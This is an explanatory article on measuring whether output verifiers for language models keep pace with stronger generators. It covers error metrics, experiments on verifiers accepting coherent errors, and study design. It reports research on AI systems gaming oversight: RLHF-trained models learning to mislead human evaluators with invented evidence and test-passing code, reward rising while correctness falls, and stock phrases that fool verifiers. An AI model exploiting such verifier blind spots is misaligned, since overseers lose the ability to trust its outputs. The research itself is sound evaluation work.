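# Measuring whether output verifiers keep pace with stronger generators: false acceptance of coherent errors

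## What output verifiers do and how their mistakes are counted

An output verifier is a model or program that judges whether a language model's output, such as an answer to a maths problem, a proof or a piece of code, is correct. The model that wrote the output is the generator. Verifiers exist because language models make mistakes in fluent prose and people don't have time to check every output by hand. Much of their appeal is that checking can be easier than solving. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them back together is easy, so a modest verifier can check a much better generator. Most language model output allows no such shortcut, and the verifier has to work through the reasoning.

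*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a verifier accepting a wrong solution. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even when both numbers are odd, which happens in 25 of the 36 equally likely pairs, or when both are 2, which adds one more pair. The answer is therefore 26/36, or 13/18. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the primes and separated the even one from the odd ones, but then wrote that both numbers had to be odd because there is only one even prime. This is false because both people can pick 2. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error and lead to 25/36. The verifier, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, accepted the solution and repeated the false step as correct in its explanation.

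The same verifier could solve the problem. It also checked a solution by the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which had listed every case correctly but then added the odd-sum case to the total and got a probability of 1. The verifier pointed out the mistake, calculated 13/18 itself and rejected the answer. Llama's mistake was a surface error, which can be seen without solving the problem. GPT-4o's solution contained a coherent error, meaning that the steps fit together although one of them is wrong. These two transcripts illustrate the failure but cannot establish how often it happens.

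### Kinds of verifier

Qwen2.5-72B served here as a prompted model judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the problem, the proposed solution and an instruction to assess it. Such judges usually write out some reasoning before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", whereas trained scoring models return a number. Some scoring models rate a whole solution, which is enough to rank several candidates, and others rate each step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces this distinction through the literature on mathematical reasoning.

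Unit tests check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected ones. Style and plausibility don't affect the result, but a wrong program passes if none of those inputs trigger its fault. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

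A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every inference obeys the rules. Its weak point is that it cannot check whether the formal statement captures the original problem. Most proofs are written in ordinary prose, so they have to be translated first. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes work that uses models for the translation, as well as the more common approach of asking a model to judge the prose proof directly.

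### Where the verdicts go

The simplest use of a verifier is filtering. The generator writes several answers, the verifier discards those it rejects, and the user sees one of the rest. A variant called rejection sampling keeps drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. A wrong answer that passes goes to the user with the verifier's apparent endorsement.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the verifier's verdict as the reward, so training makes the generator more likely to produce outputs the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a certain kind of error, training reinforces that error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls the acceptance of an incorrect output a "silent false positive" because nothing in the reward signal distinguishes it from the acceptance of a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out conditions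 under which the reward keeps rising while correctness falls.

Verifiers also grade models on benchmarks, where they normally see the reference answer and only have to decide whether the model's answer matches it. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct receives the question, the true answer and the predicted answer, and replies yes or no. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a model trained for the same job. Matching can be difficult, for instance when the verifier must recognise that two formulas are equivalent, but it is much easier than the task Qwen2.5-72B faced with the six primes. In deployment no reference answer exists, and "verifier" without qualification means one that works without it.

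### The two-by-two table

Overall accuracy is not very informative about a verifier because it combines two different mistakes, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one. A table that compares the verifier's verdicts with whether each output is actually correct counts these mistakes separately. In a made-up example, a generator writes 50 answers, 30 of them correct, and a verifier judges them all.

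| | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| Verifier rejects | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Whether an output counts as correct depends on how the reference label is defined. Zhou and colleagues count a response as correct if its final answer matches the known one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as incorrect, and a verifier that accepts it has made a mistake. The same verdicts can therefore yield different error rates under the two rules.

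| Measure | Calculation | Value | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 27 / 30 | 0.90 | true positive rate, sensitivity, recall |
| False pass rate | 8 / 20 | 0.40 | false positive rate, false acceptance rate |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 | 0.75 | macro-recall |
| Precision | 27 / 35 | 0.77 | positive predictive value |
| Verifier gain | 0.77 − 0.60 | 0.17 | verification gain |

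The true pass rate and the false pass rate each use counts from only one column. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 40% of the incorrect ones. Some papers report the true negative rate, the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier rejects. It is 12/20 here, or 0.60, and always equals 1 minus the false pass rate.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true pass rate and the true negative rate. A verifier that accepted everything would be right on 30 of the 50 outputs, an ordinary accuracy of 0.60, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as tossing a coin. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend the measure for choosing between model judges and show that it carries the same information as Youden's J, an older statistic from medical testing. J is the true pass rate minus the false pass rate, which is 0.50 for the verifier in our example,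 and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2.

Precision reads along the top row instead. It is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which is what a user who sees only accepted answers cares about. But part of the 0.77 is the generator's own doing, since 60% of its answers were correct before anyone checked them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore subtract the generator's accuracy and call the difference verifier gain. Write *a* for the generator's accuracy, *t* for the true pass rate and *f* for the false pass rate. Then

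precision = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

and, after subtracting *a* and tidying up,

verifier gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

With *a* = 0.6, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, this gives 0.12/0.70, or 0.17, as in the table. As long as the generator gets some answers right and some wrong, the gain is positive exactly when *t* is larger than *f*. If the verifier passes wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, the gain is zero, however high that rate is.

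Lu and colleagues tested whether the calculated gain predicts the actual improvement in accuracy. They ran rejection sampling with 144 pairings of generator and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The correlation was considerably stronger at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because the formula describes the limit of unlimited attempts.

To calculate their version of the gain, Zhou and colleagues find the share of correct answers among those accepted for each problem, then average over problems. If the verifier rejects every answer to a problem, they use the generator's own accuracy instead. Averaging this way can give a very different result from pooling all the accepted answers. Suppose the verifier accepts ten answers to an easy problem, all correct, and two answers to a hard one, both wrong. Pooling the answers gives a precision of 10/12, or 0.83, while averaging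 over the two problems gives 0.50. A figure for verifier gain is hard to interpret unless readers know which method produced it.

### AUROC

All the rates above require a verifier to accept or reject each output. A verifier that gives scores can do this only after someone sets a threshold above which outputs are accepted. Lowering the threshold can raise the true pass rate and the false pass rate, but never lowers either. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as one half.

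One can do this by hand for a small set. For example, three correct outputs with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three incorrect ones with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 form nine correct-incorrect pairs.

| Correct output's score | against 0.8 | against 0.4 | against 0.2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

The correct output wins 6½ of the 9 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.72. A perfect ranking would give 1, and scores unrelated to correctness would give about 0.5. The "area" in the name comes from an equivalent calculation, which plots the true pass rate against the false pass rate for every possible threshold, joins the points, and measures the area under the line. This also gives 0.72 for these six scores.

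At a threshold of 0.5, this verifier accepts two of the three correct outputs and one of the three incorrect ones. These counts cannot be worked out from the AUROC alone. If a verifier answers only yes or no, the AUROC can still be computed by scoring yes as 1 and no as 0, and it then equals the balanced accuracy. Both are 0.75 for the 50 invented outputs.

### Two traps in reading papers

The meaning of "false positive" depends on what a paper counts as positive. In most work on verifiers, acceptance is the positive result, so a false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepted. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) instead counts an incorrect step as positive, because its aim is to detect errors. It traces how information flows inside a model as the model writes each step of a solution, and trains a classifier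 to spot faulty steps from the structure of that trace. A false positive is then a sound step that the classifier flags as faulty. On the invented table, this definition gives a false positive rate of 3/30, or 10%, while the usual one gives 40%.

One of their headline measures is FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the incorrect steps. On their synthetic arithmetic problems it was 37.09%, against 63.33% for the best competing method. This means that about 37% of the correct steps were wrongly flagged, while about 5% of the incorrect steps were missed. A reader who assumed the usual convention would think that more than a third of the errors were missed. Switching conventions does not change AUROC, provided that the scores are reversed too, because every pair still compares the same way. Precision, as Collot and colleagues note, becomes a different quantity,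 in this case the share of rejected outputs that really are wrong, which is 12/15 in the invented table.

"False-accept rate" is worse, because authors can use it differently even when they agree on which class is positive. Some mean the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, which is the false pass rate. Others mean the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. In the invented table, the first is 8/20 (40%) and the second is 8/35 (23%).

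*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates separately. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Language models now write such kernels, and programs called validators decide which to accept. Li and colleagues studied six validators and 716 kernels, using a slower, stricter audit that they built. It checks whether the kernel computes the right result, whether it does the work itself rather than calling a ready-made library when the task requires that, and whether its measured speed is genuine. The audit passed or failed 569 kernels and left the other 147 undecided. Both rates count the accepted kernels that fail the audit. The "false-accept rate" is that count as a share of accepted kernels, and the "miss rate" is the same count as a share of failing kernels.

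| Validator and set of kernels | Accepted kernels that fail | False-accept rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM, two main sets | 233 | 233/329 = 70.8% | 233/268 = 86.9% |
| CUDA-Agent, CUDA-L1 set | 23 | 23/23 = 100% | 23/148 = 15.5% |
| MusaCoder, deliberate violations | 1 | 1/3 = 33.3% | 1/56 = 1.8% |

Every kernel CUDA-Agent accepted was wrong, because only two of the 150 CUDA-L1 kernels with a decided label passed the audit and it rejected both. However, it accepted only a fairly small share of the wrong kernels. MusaCoder's row comes from kernels that Li and colleagues constructed to break the rule against library calls, a pattern MusaCoder checks for. It wrongly accepted one of 56, which was one of only three kernels it accepted in all.

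These figures depend on how strictly one reads the tasks. Two human reviewers assessed a sample of 120 kernels without knowing the audit's verdicts, and they allowed library calls that a task openly declared. Their labels imply that 51.6% of the kernels KernelGYM accepted in the main sets were defective, compared with 70.8% in the audit. The difference between the two denominators remains with either set of labels. The miss rate, also called the false pass rate, is the relevant measure of whether a verifier catches errors.

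Every number in the two-by-two table is specific to one generator, one verifier and one set of problems. A better generator will make fewer mistakes on the same problems, but they will also be different mistakes, perhaps fewer like Llama's and more like GPT-4o's, and the verifier may reject a smaller share of them. Zhou and colleagues find that verifiers accept the errors of stronger generators more often.

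## Evidence that stronger generators' errors are accepted more often

The evidence comes mainly from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models check one another's work. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both generator and verifier, making 225 pairings. The problems came from 12 benchmarks. Eight supplied 2,347 maths problems, from school word problems to olympiad questions. One supplied 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and the other three supplied 901 problems in logic, reading and graduate-level science.

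Each generator attempted every problem 64 times. A generator's strength is measured by its share of correct attempts, averaged over all problems. A problem's difficulty is measured by the share of correct attempts at it, averaged over all generators, so an easy problem is one that most models usually solve. The verifiers then judged eight of each generator's 64 attempts at a problem, four correct and four incorrect where the generator had produced enough of both. They saw no reference answer and explained each verdict in writing.

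Zhou and colleagues compared how often verifiers rejected each generator's errors, using only problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Comparing rejection rates across all problems would be misleading, because a strong generator fails mostly on hard problems while a weak one fails on easy ones too. For each problem, they randomly picked one wrong solution from each generator, repeated this eight times and averaged the results. They treated correct solutions the same way, using problems that every generator solved at least once.

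### Rejection rates fall as generators improve

On maths, the Qwen2.5-72B verifier accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. The verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, which may explain part of the rise in this pairing. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the share of wrong solutions accepted rose for nearly all 15 verifiers and in all three subject areas.

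The true pass rate changed much less, staying above 0.7 in most pairings and approaching 1 for the strongest generators. The verifier therefore has very little ability to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy could not exceed (1 + 0.17)/2, or 0.585.

By the formula for precision, filtering improves accuracy less when the false pass rate is higher. For a hypothetical generator that is right 80% of the time and a verifier that accepts all its correct answers, filtering raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.93 if the false pass rate is 0.32. If the false pass rate is 0.83, accuracy rises only to 0.83.

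Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they filtered real answers. With GPT-4o as the verifier on 181 fairly easy maths problems, the gain from filtering was largest for weak to medium generators. Filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. For strong generators, the gain never rose much above 0.1, whether the verifier was GPT-4o or the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

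The trend held under several changes to the set-up. Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B either to solve the problem itself before judging the solution or to grade step by step. With both prompts, the rejection rate fell as generators got stronger. It also fell when they repeated the maths experiment with Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times the size of their largest open model.

They also tested two reasoning models as verifiers, the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3 in a mode that writes out long reasoning before the verdict. Both rejected fewer errors from stronger generators. The drop may have been smaller than for the ordinary verifiers, since Zhou and colleagues describe the heatmap colours as going from red to white instead of red to blue. The reasoning models also rejected more errors on easier problems, which the ordinary verifiers did not do consistently.

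No generator in the experiment used this kind of extended reasoning, and all the models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The experiment also kept the verifier fixed while the generator improved, so we can't infer from it what happens when developers replace both, which depends on how much better the new verifier is.

### Problem difficulty and the verifier's own ability

When Zhou and colleagues split the problems into four groups by difficulty, verifiers accepted correct solutions more often as the problems got easier, but how often they rejected wrong ones followed no clear trend.

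This seems to happen because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the bags end up with the same contents if he picks either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. The small model Qwen2.5-3B got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

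Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read the explanations GPT-4o gave when it rejected correct solutions. On the hard problems, 39.1% of these explanations contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution.

Verifiers that solve more problems themselves also verify better overall, but the relationship depends on problem difficulty. The correlation between solving ability and balanced accuracy was strongest, at above 0.9, on medium problems, which the models solved in 40 to 50% of attempts. On hard maths problems, solved in 10 to 30% of attempts, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65.

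Within the easier part of that hard range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they verified almost equally well. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will detect mistakes in another's solution.

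On hard logic and science questions, verifiers did worse than a coin toss. This can happen when a verifier solves multiple-choice questions itself and gets them wrong. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts about half the wrong ones, because a wrong answer matches its own choice about half the time. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5)/2, or 0.25.

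A verifier can also score better overall while accepting more wrong answers. Lu and colleagues compared 21 verifiers of different ability and found that those better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. On Zhou and colleagues' logic and science problems, GPT-4o rejected a smaller share of the strongest generator's errors than Qwen2.5-7B did, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher because it accepted more of the correct answers.

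### Whether coherence explains the trend

According to Zhou and colleagues, the rejection rate falls because coherent errors, like GPT-4o's in the primes problem, replace surface errors as generators improve.

To test this beyond individual examples, they had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong solutions from all 15 generators for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical fact, and missing final answers. The share of wrong solutions with such an error fell as the generators got stronger.

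This fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because the analysis compares generators with one another and never matches the kind of error in a solution with the verdict on that solution. To see why this matters, suppose a weak and a strong generator each produce 100 wrong solutions.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 60 | 20 |
| Coherent errors | 40 | 80 |
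| Accepted if the verifier passes 10% of surface errors and 80% of coherent ones | 6 + 32 = 38 | 2 + 64 = 66 |
| Accepted if the verifier passes 38% of the weak generator's errors and 66% of the strong one's, whatever their kind | 38 | 66 |

The totals are the same in both cases. In the first, coherence explains the whole difference. In the second, something else about the stronger generator's solutions affects the verifier's verdicts, and the decline in surface errors is a coincidence. Only a table of verdicts by error type would distinguish the two cases. Zhou and colleagues have the data for one, since they ran the surface-error analysis on the same 98,782 wrong solutions they used for the rejection rates.

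We can at least work out how large the shift in error types would have to be. If the kind of error alone decides the verdict, then

rise in false pass rate = rise in share of coherent errors × (acceptance of coherent errors − acceptance of surface errors).

The term in brackets cannot exceed 1. The false pass rate rose by 51 percentage points between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, so a change in the mix of surface and coherent errors could explain the whole rise only if the share of coherent errors grew by at least 51 points. With the acceptance rates in the invented example, which differ by 0.7, the share would have to grow by 73 points. If it grew by less, something else must also have contributed. For example, a strong generator's coherent errors may be subtler than a weak one's.

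The count of surface errors may be inaccurate too. GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model checking solutions, so it may miss more defects in the work of stronger generators. It was told that every solution was wrong, which should help, but missed defects could still account for some of the decline in surface errors. The distinction between surface and coherent errors is also unclear. The instructions list mistakes about odd and even numbers among the basic errors, so GPT-4o's solution to the primes problem, the main example of a coherent error, might count as a surface error.

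There are other possible explanations for the trend:

- **Shared mistakes.** A verifier that solves the problem itself will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Strong generators may be left with mostly the mistakes that other models make too. This can't explain the primes example, because the verifier found the right answer when it checked Llama's solution.
- **Style.** Verifiers may respond to features of a text that have little to do with its reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* reports attacks in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false pass rate of Qwen2.5-72B to 66.8%. Such attacks contain no argument that could be coherent.
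- **Wrong answer keys.** If a benchmark's own answer is wrong, the experiment counts a correct solution as an error and the verifier's acceptance of it as a false pass. Strong generators produce more of these correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to recognise equivalent answers, but all of them relied on the same key.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper about systems that pass an output through several checks, cites Zhou and colleagues for the claim that stronger generators' errors are harder to detect, and uses this claim as its starting point. It gives each wrong output its own probability of acceptance and treats outputs with a probability close to 1 as the dangerous cases.

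An average acceptance rate can conceal errors that the verifier accepts every time. If an output needed three positive verdicts out of three to pass, and each of Qwen3-32B's errors had an independent 83% chance of acceptance each time, 57% of the errors (0.83³) would pass. If the verifier instead always accepted the same 83% of errors and never accepted the rest, 83% would pass. Zhou and colleagues collected one verdict per solution with random sampling switched off, so their results are compatible with either possibility.

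The theoretical paper also argues that tests must use the generator's own errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports an apparent counterexample, in which the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM had a false pass rate of only 2.0%. However, the wrong solutions were correct ones that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and the model also rejected 39.2% of the correct solutions. A different verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark. AceMath's low rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a strong generator's errors.

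### A comparison using scores

Zhou and colleagues found that the pass rates for correct and incorrect answers both rise with generator strength. The verifier may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or it may just be more lenient towards strong generators, in which case a stricter threshold might solve much of the problem. Distinguishing these explanations requires scores rather than yes/no verdicts.

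Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a score based on how surprising one model finds another's answer. The verifier reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the question and the tokens before it. For an answer with *T* tokens and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the score is

exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ₜ).

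A high score suggests a mistake. A one-token answer scores 2 if the verifier gives it a probability of 0.5, and 100 if the probability is 0.01. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives that token a low probability, so the answer scores high. The method takes little compute because the verifier generates no text, but it is cruder than the written assessments in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

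They compared AUROC with the gap in accuracy between the two models. If errors become harder to detect as a generator catches up with its verifier, AUROC should be lower when the gap is small. This happened on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the correlation was 0.63 (*p* = 0.03). The correlations on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (0.12, *p* = 0.71), and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (−0.22, *p* = 0.43), did not differ significantly from zero.

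The accuracy gap changes with both the verifier and the generator. Their full results also let us compare generators using a single verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, and this comparison is closer to what Zhou and colleagues did. Each cell below gives the generator's accuracy followed by the AUROC for detecting its errors. The TriviaQA questions came with a supporting passage.

| Generator | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
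|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 0.24 / 0.828 | 0.22 / 0.777 | 0.05 / 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.42 / 0.841 | 0.41 / 0.816 | 0.24 / 0.664 |
| Llama-3 1B | 0.43 / 0.786 | 0.55 / 0.688 | 0.37 / 0.652 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.56 / 0.711 | 0.64 / 0.421 | 0.54 / 0.662 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.56 / 0.896 | 0.51 / 0.466 | 0.84 / 0.739 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.62 / 0.694 | 0.43 / 0.772 | 0.61 / 0.609 |

On TriviaQA, errors from the three most accurate generators were much harder to detect. For Mistral, detection was worse than chance. MMLU shows a similar decline except for OLMo, whose errors were the easiest to detect. GSM8K shows the opposite trend, with the highest AUROC for the most accurate generator and the lowest for the least accurate. This may be because the method is weak on long solutions, where a few wrong tokens can be hard to detect among many unsurprising ones.

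Gorbett and Jana also tested a check in which the verifier answers each question and flags any generator answer that differs from its own. With Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, this check had its lowest AUROC on the most accurate generator in both MMLU (0.760, against 0.800 to 0.843 for the others) and GSM8K (0.916, against 0.950 to 0.985). There was no such decline on TriviaQA. These results somewhat support Zhou and colleagues' finding, but the differences are much smaller than the drop from 68% to 17%.

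None of these comparisons is limited to problems that every generator got wrong, so differences between the problems each generator missed may affect the results. All the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The verifier was always at least as accurate as the generator, so the comparisons don't cover cases where a generator has overtaken its verifier.

### Human evaluators

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), found a similar rise in false acceptance among people in an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, though in practice an automatic reward replaces human ratings for most of the training.

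The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Two rewards were tried for the reading task, one based on human judgments of similar answers and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming reward was based on running the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code.

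The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues calculated false pass rates on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
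| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' comments are consistent with the coherence explanation. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluators' tests but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

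The models barely improved at the tasks, so the experiment tests the effect of pressure to win approval rather than of greater ability. A follow-up on 160 of the questions separates the two more clearly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct, accuracy improved and the false pass rate rose much less. For the reading task, they attribute this to the lack of any reward for persuasive arguments, and note that the model's explanations often left evaluators unsure. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily make more convincing mistakes, at least over the small improvement in this experiment.

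The main result is also disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the full critique they call their counter-evidence partial, but they think the bugs are serious enough to cast doubt on the conclusions.

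## Choosing generators, problems and reliable labels

Zhou and colleagues' results cover only the models they tested, so testing whether a newer verifier keeps pace requires fresh outputs. In the basic design, several generators answer the same problems, one verifier judges the answers, and reference labels record which answers were wrong. But a poor choice of problems or labels can raise the false pass rate even though the verifier hasn't changed and the errors are no harder to reject.

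### The generators and the verifier

The generators should range from less to more accurate, as measured on the problems used in the experiment, because model size is a poor guide to accuracy. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 20 answers per question from each of nine models and calculated the share that were correct. On olympiad-style maths problems, four models scored between 0.17 and 0.26 and the other five between 0.42 and 0.50. Qwen2.5-7B was in the stronger group, ahead of the larger Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

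Comparing two generators can show a difference but can't establish a trend. In Gorbett and Jana's MMLU results, OLMo-3 7B was the exception to the decline, so comparing it with one weak model would have suggested the opposite trend. Using five or six generators from several developers makes it easier to spot such an exception and to separate the effect of accuracy from traits specific to one model family.

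All generators should get the same instructions and output length limit. An answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong, but a verifier can reject it without following the reasoning, so these answers need to be counted separately. The errors must also be the generator's own, not invented or taken from another model.

The verifier, its prompt and any threshold stay fixed throughout, because a team that retrains its verifier between generators measures the effect of the retraining along with that of the generators. Singh and colleagues found such an effect in their main experiment, where they trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair by the same generator. On the maths problems, every judge trained on weak generators' answers did worse on strong generators' answers, and training on strong answers instead improved the results. The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen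 in training, so the test problems should be new to the verifier.

*Checking the Checkers* recommends reporting the verifier's version and configuration, its output limit and the share of invalid responses. Invalid responses can affect the false pass rate. When a verifier reached its output limit before giving a verdict, Zhou and colleagues counted half an acceptance, so a verifier that never finished would have a false pass rate of 50%. If strong generators write longer solutions and the verifier fails to finish more often on them, this rule accounts for part of any change in the false pass rate.

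The verifier should not know which model wrote an answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies models that check answers to questions about medical images, hides the generator's identity from every verifier. This means removing model names and any stock phrases in which a model introduces itself.

Length and formatting are harder to remove. Zhou and colleagues instruct the verifier to ignore both in their standard prompt, but it may still be influenced by them. It is safer to record each output's length and features such as headings, bullet points and a boxed final answer, then compare wrong answers of similar length and layout from different generators. If the rise in false passes then disappears, length or layout may explain it.

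This adjustment can also remove part of the effect under study. A strong generator may write a longer solution because it works through more cases, which makes its mistake harder to find. Reporting the false pass rate with and without the adjustment shows how much the adjustment changes the rate.

### Matching the problems

A stronger generator fails on different problems than a weaker one, and errors on those problems may be easier or harder to reject regardless of which generator makes them. For example, a verifier might accept 20% of both generators' errors on easy problems and 60% of their errors on hard ones.

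| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy problems | 60 | 5 |
| Errors on hard problems | 90 | 45 |
| Errors accepted | 12 + 54 = 66 | 1 + 27 = 28 |
| False pass rate | 66/150 = 44% | 28/50 = 56% |

The false pass rate rises by 12 percentage points only because hard problems make up a larger share of the strong generator's failures. On any given problem, its errors are no harder to reject than the weak generator's. Comparing raw false pass rates is especially risky for verifiers that reason at length, because the two such verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment rejected more errors on easier problems.

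The usual remedy is to match the problems, as Zhou and colleagues did, so that every generator contributes the same number of wrong answers to each problem. Any remaining difference in the false pass rate then comes from the answers.

The drawback is that only contested problems remain, those on which even the strongest generator sometimes fails. Which problems qualify depends on the number of attempts. If a generator solves a problem 99% of the time, it has a 47% chance of at least one error in 64 attempts (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) but only an 8% chance in eight. Adding a stronger generator to the series shrinks the set again and can change the figures for all the other generators, so old and new results are comparable only after the old ones are recalculated on the new set.

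Matching also gives problems that a generator rarely fails the same weight as problems it usually fails. A problem it fails once in 64 attempts supplies as many errors as one it fails 60 times. A study needs both the matched rate, which can show whether errors have become harder to reject, and the unmatched rate, which reflects the proportions in which users encounter errors.

*Verification Mirage* uses a regression instead of strict matching. The regression predicts whether a verifier accepts a wrong answer from the identity of the verifier, the generator and the dataset, and gives each question its own baseline. A question whose errors fool every verifier gets a high baseline, so those acceptances aren't attributed to the generator that made the errors. The generator terms then measure how readily verifiers accept each model's errors, after adjusting for the questions. This method keeps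 problems that only some generators got wrong, but it assumes that the difference between two generators is the same on every question, apart from chance. A question that only one generator fails still provides little information about that difference.

### How many outputs it takes

Strong generators make few errors, so collecting enough of them takes many outputs. To get *e* errors from a generator with accuracy *a*, one needs about *e*/(1 − *a*) outputs. For 400 errors:

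| Accuracy | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 2,000 |
| 95% | 8,000 |
| 99% | 40,000 |

The verifier needs to judge only a sample of the correct outputs to estimate the true pass rate. But every output needs a label, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. An automatic answer key can easily label 8,000 outputs, but most teams couldn't get experts to review that many.

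Benchmarks are often too small to supply enough errors in one pass. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard maths problems written by mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the full collection has 338 problems, so a generator that solved 95% of them would leave about 17 errors. The obvious solution is to sample each problem many times. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems, which produced about 284,000 outputs per generator.

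Repeated attempts at the same problem tell us less about a verifier than attempts at new problems. Suppose a generator makes 64 attempts at each of 125 problems and gets 400 of the 8,000 outputs wrong. If it always solves 110 of the problems, all 400 errors come from the other 15, at about 27 per problem. Many of these may be the same mistake in different words. The errors would then amount to closer to 15 independent tests of the verifier than 400, and a margin of error that assumes 400 would be too narrow.

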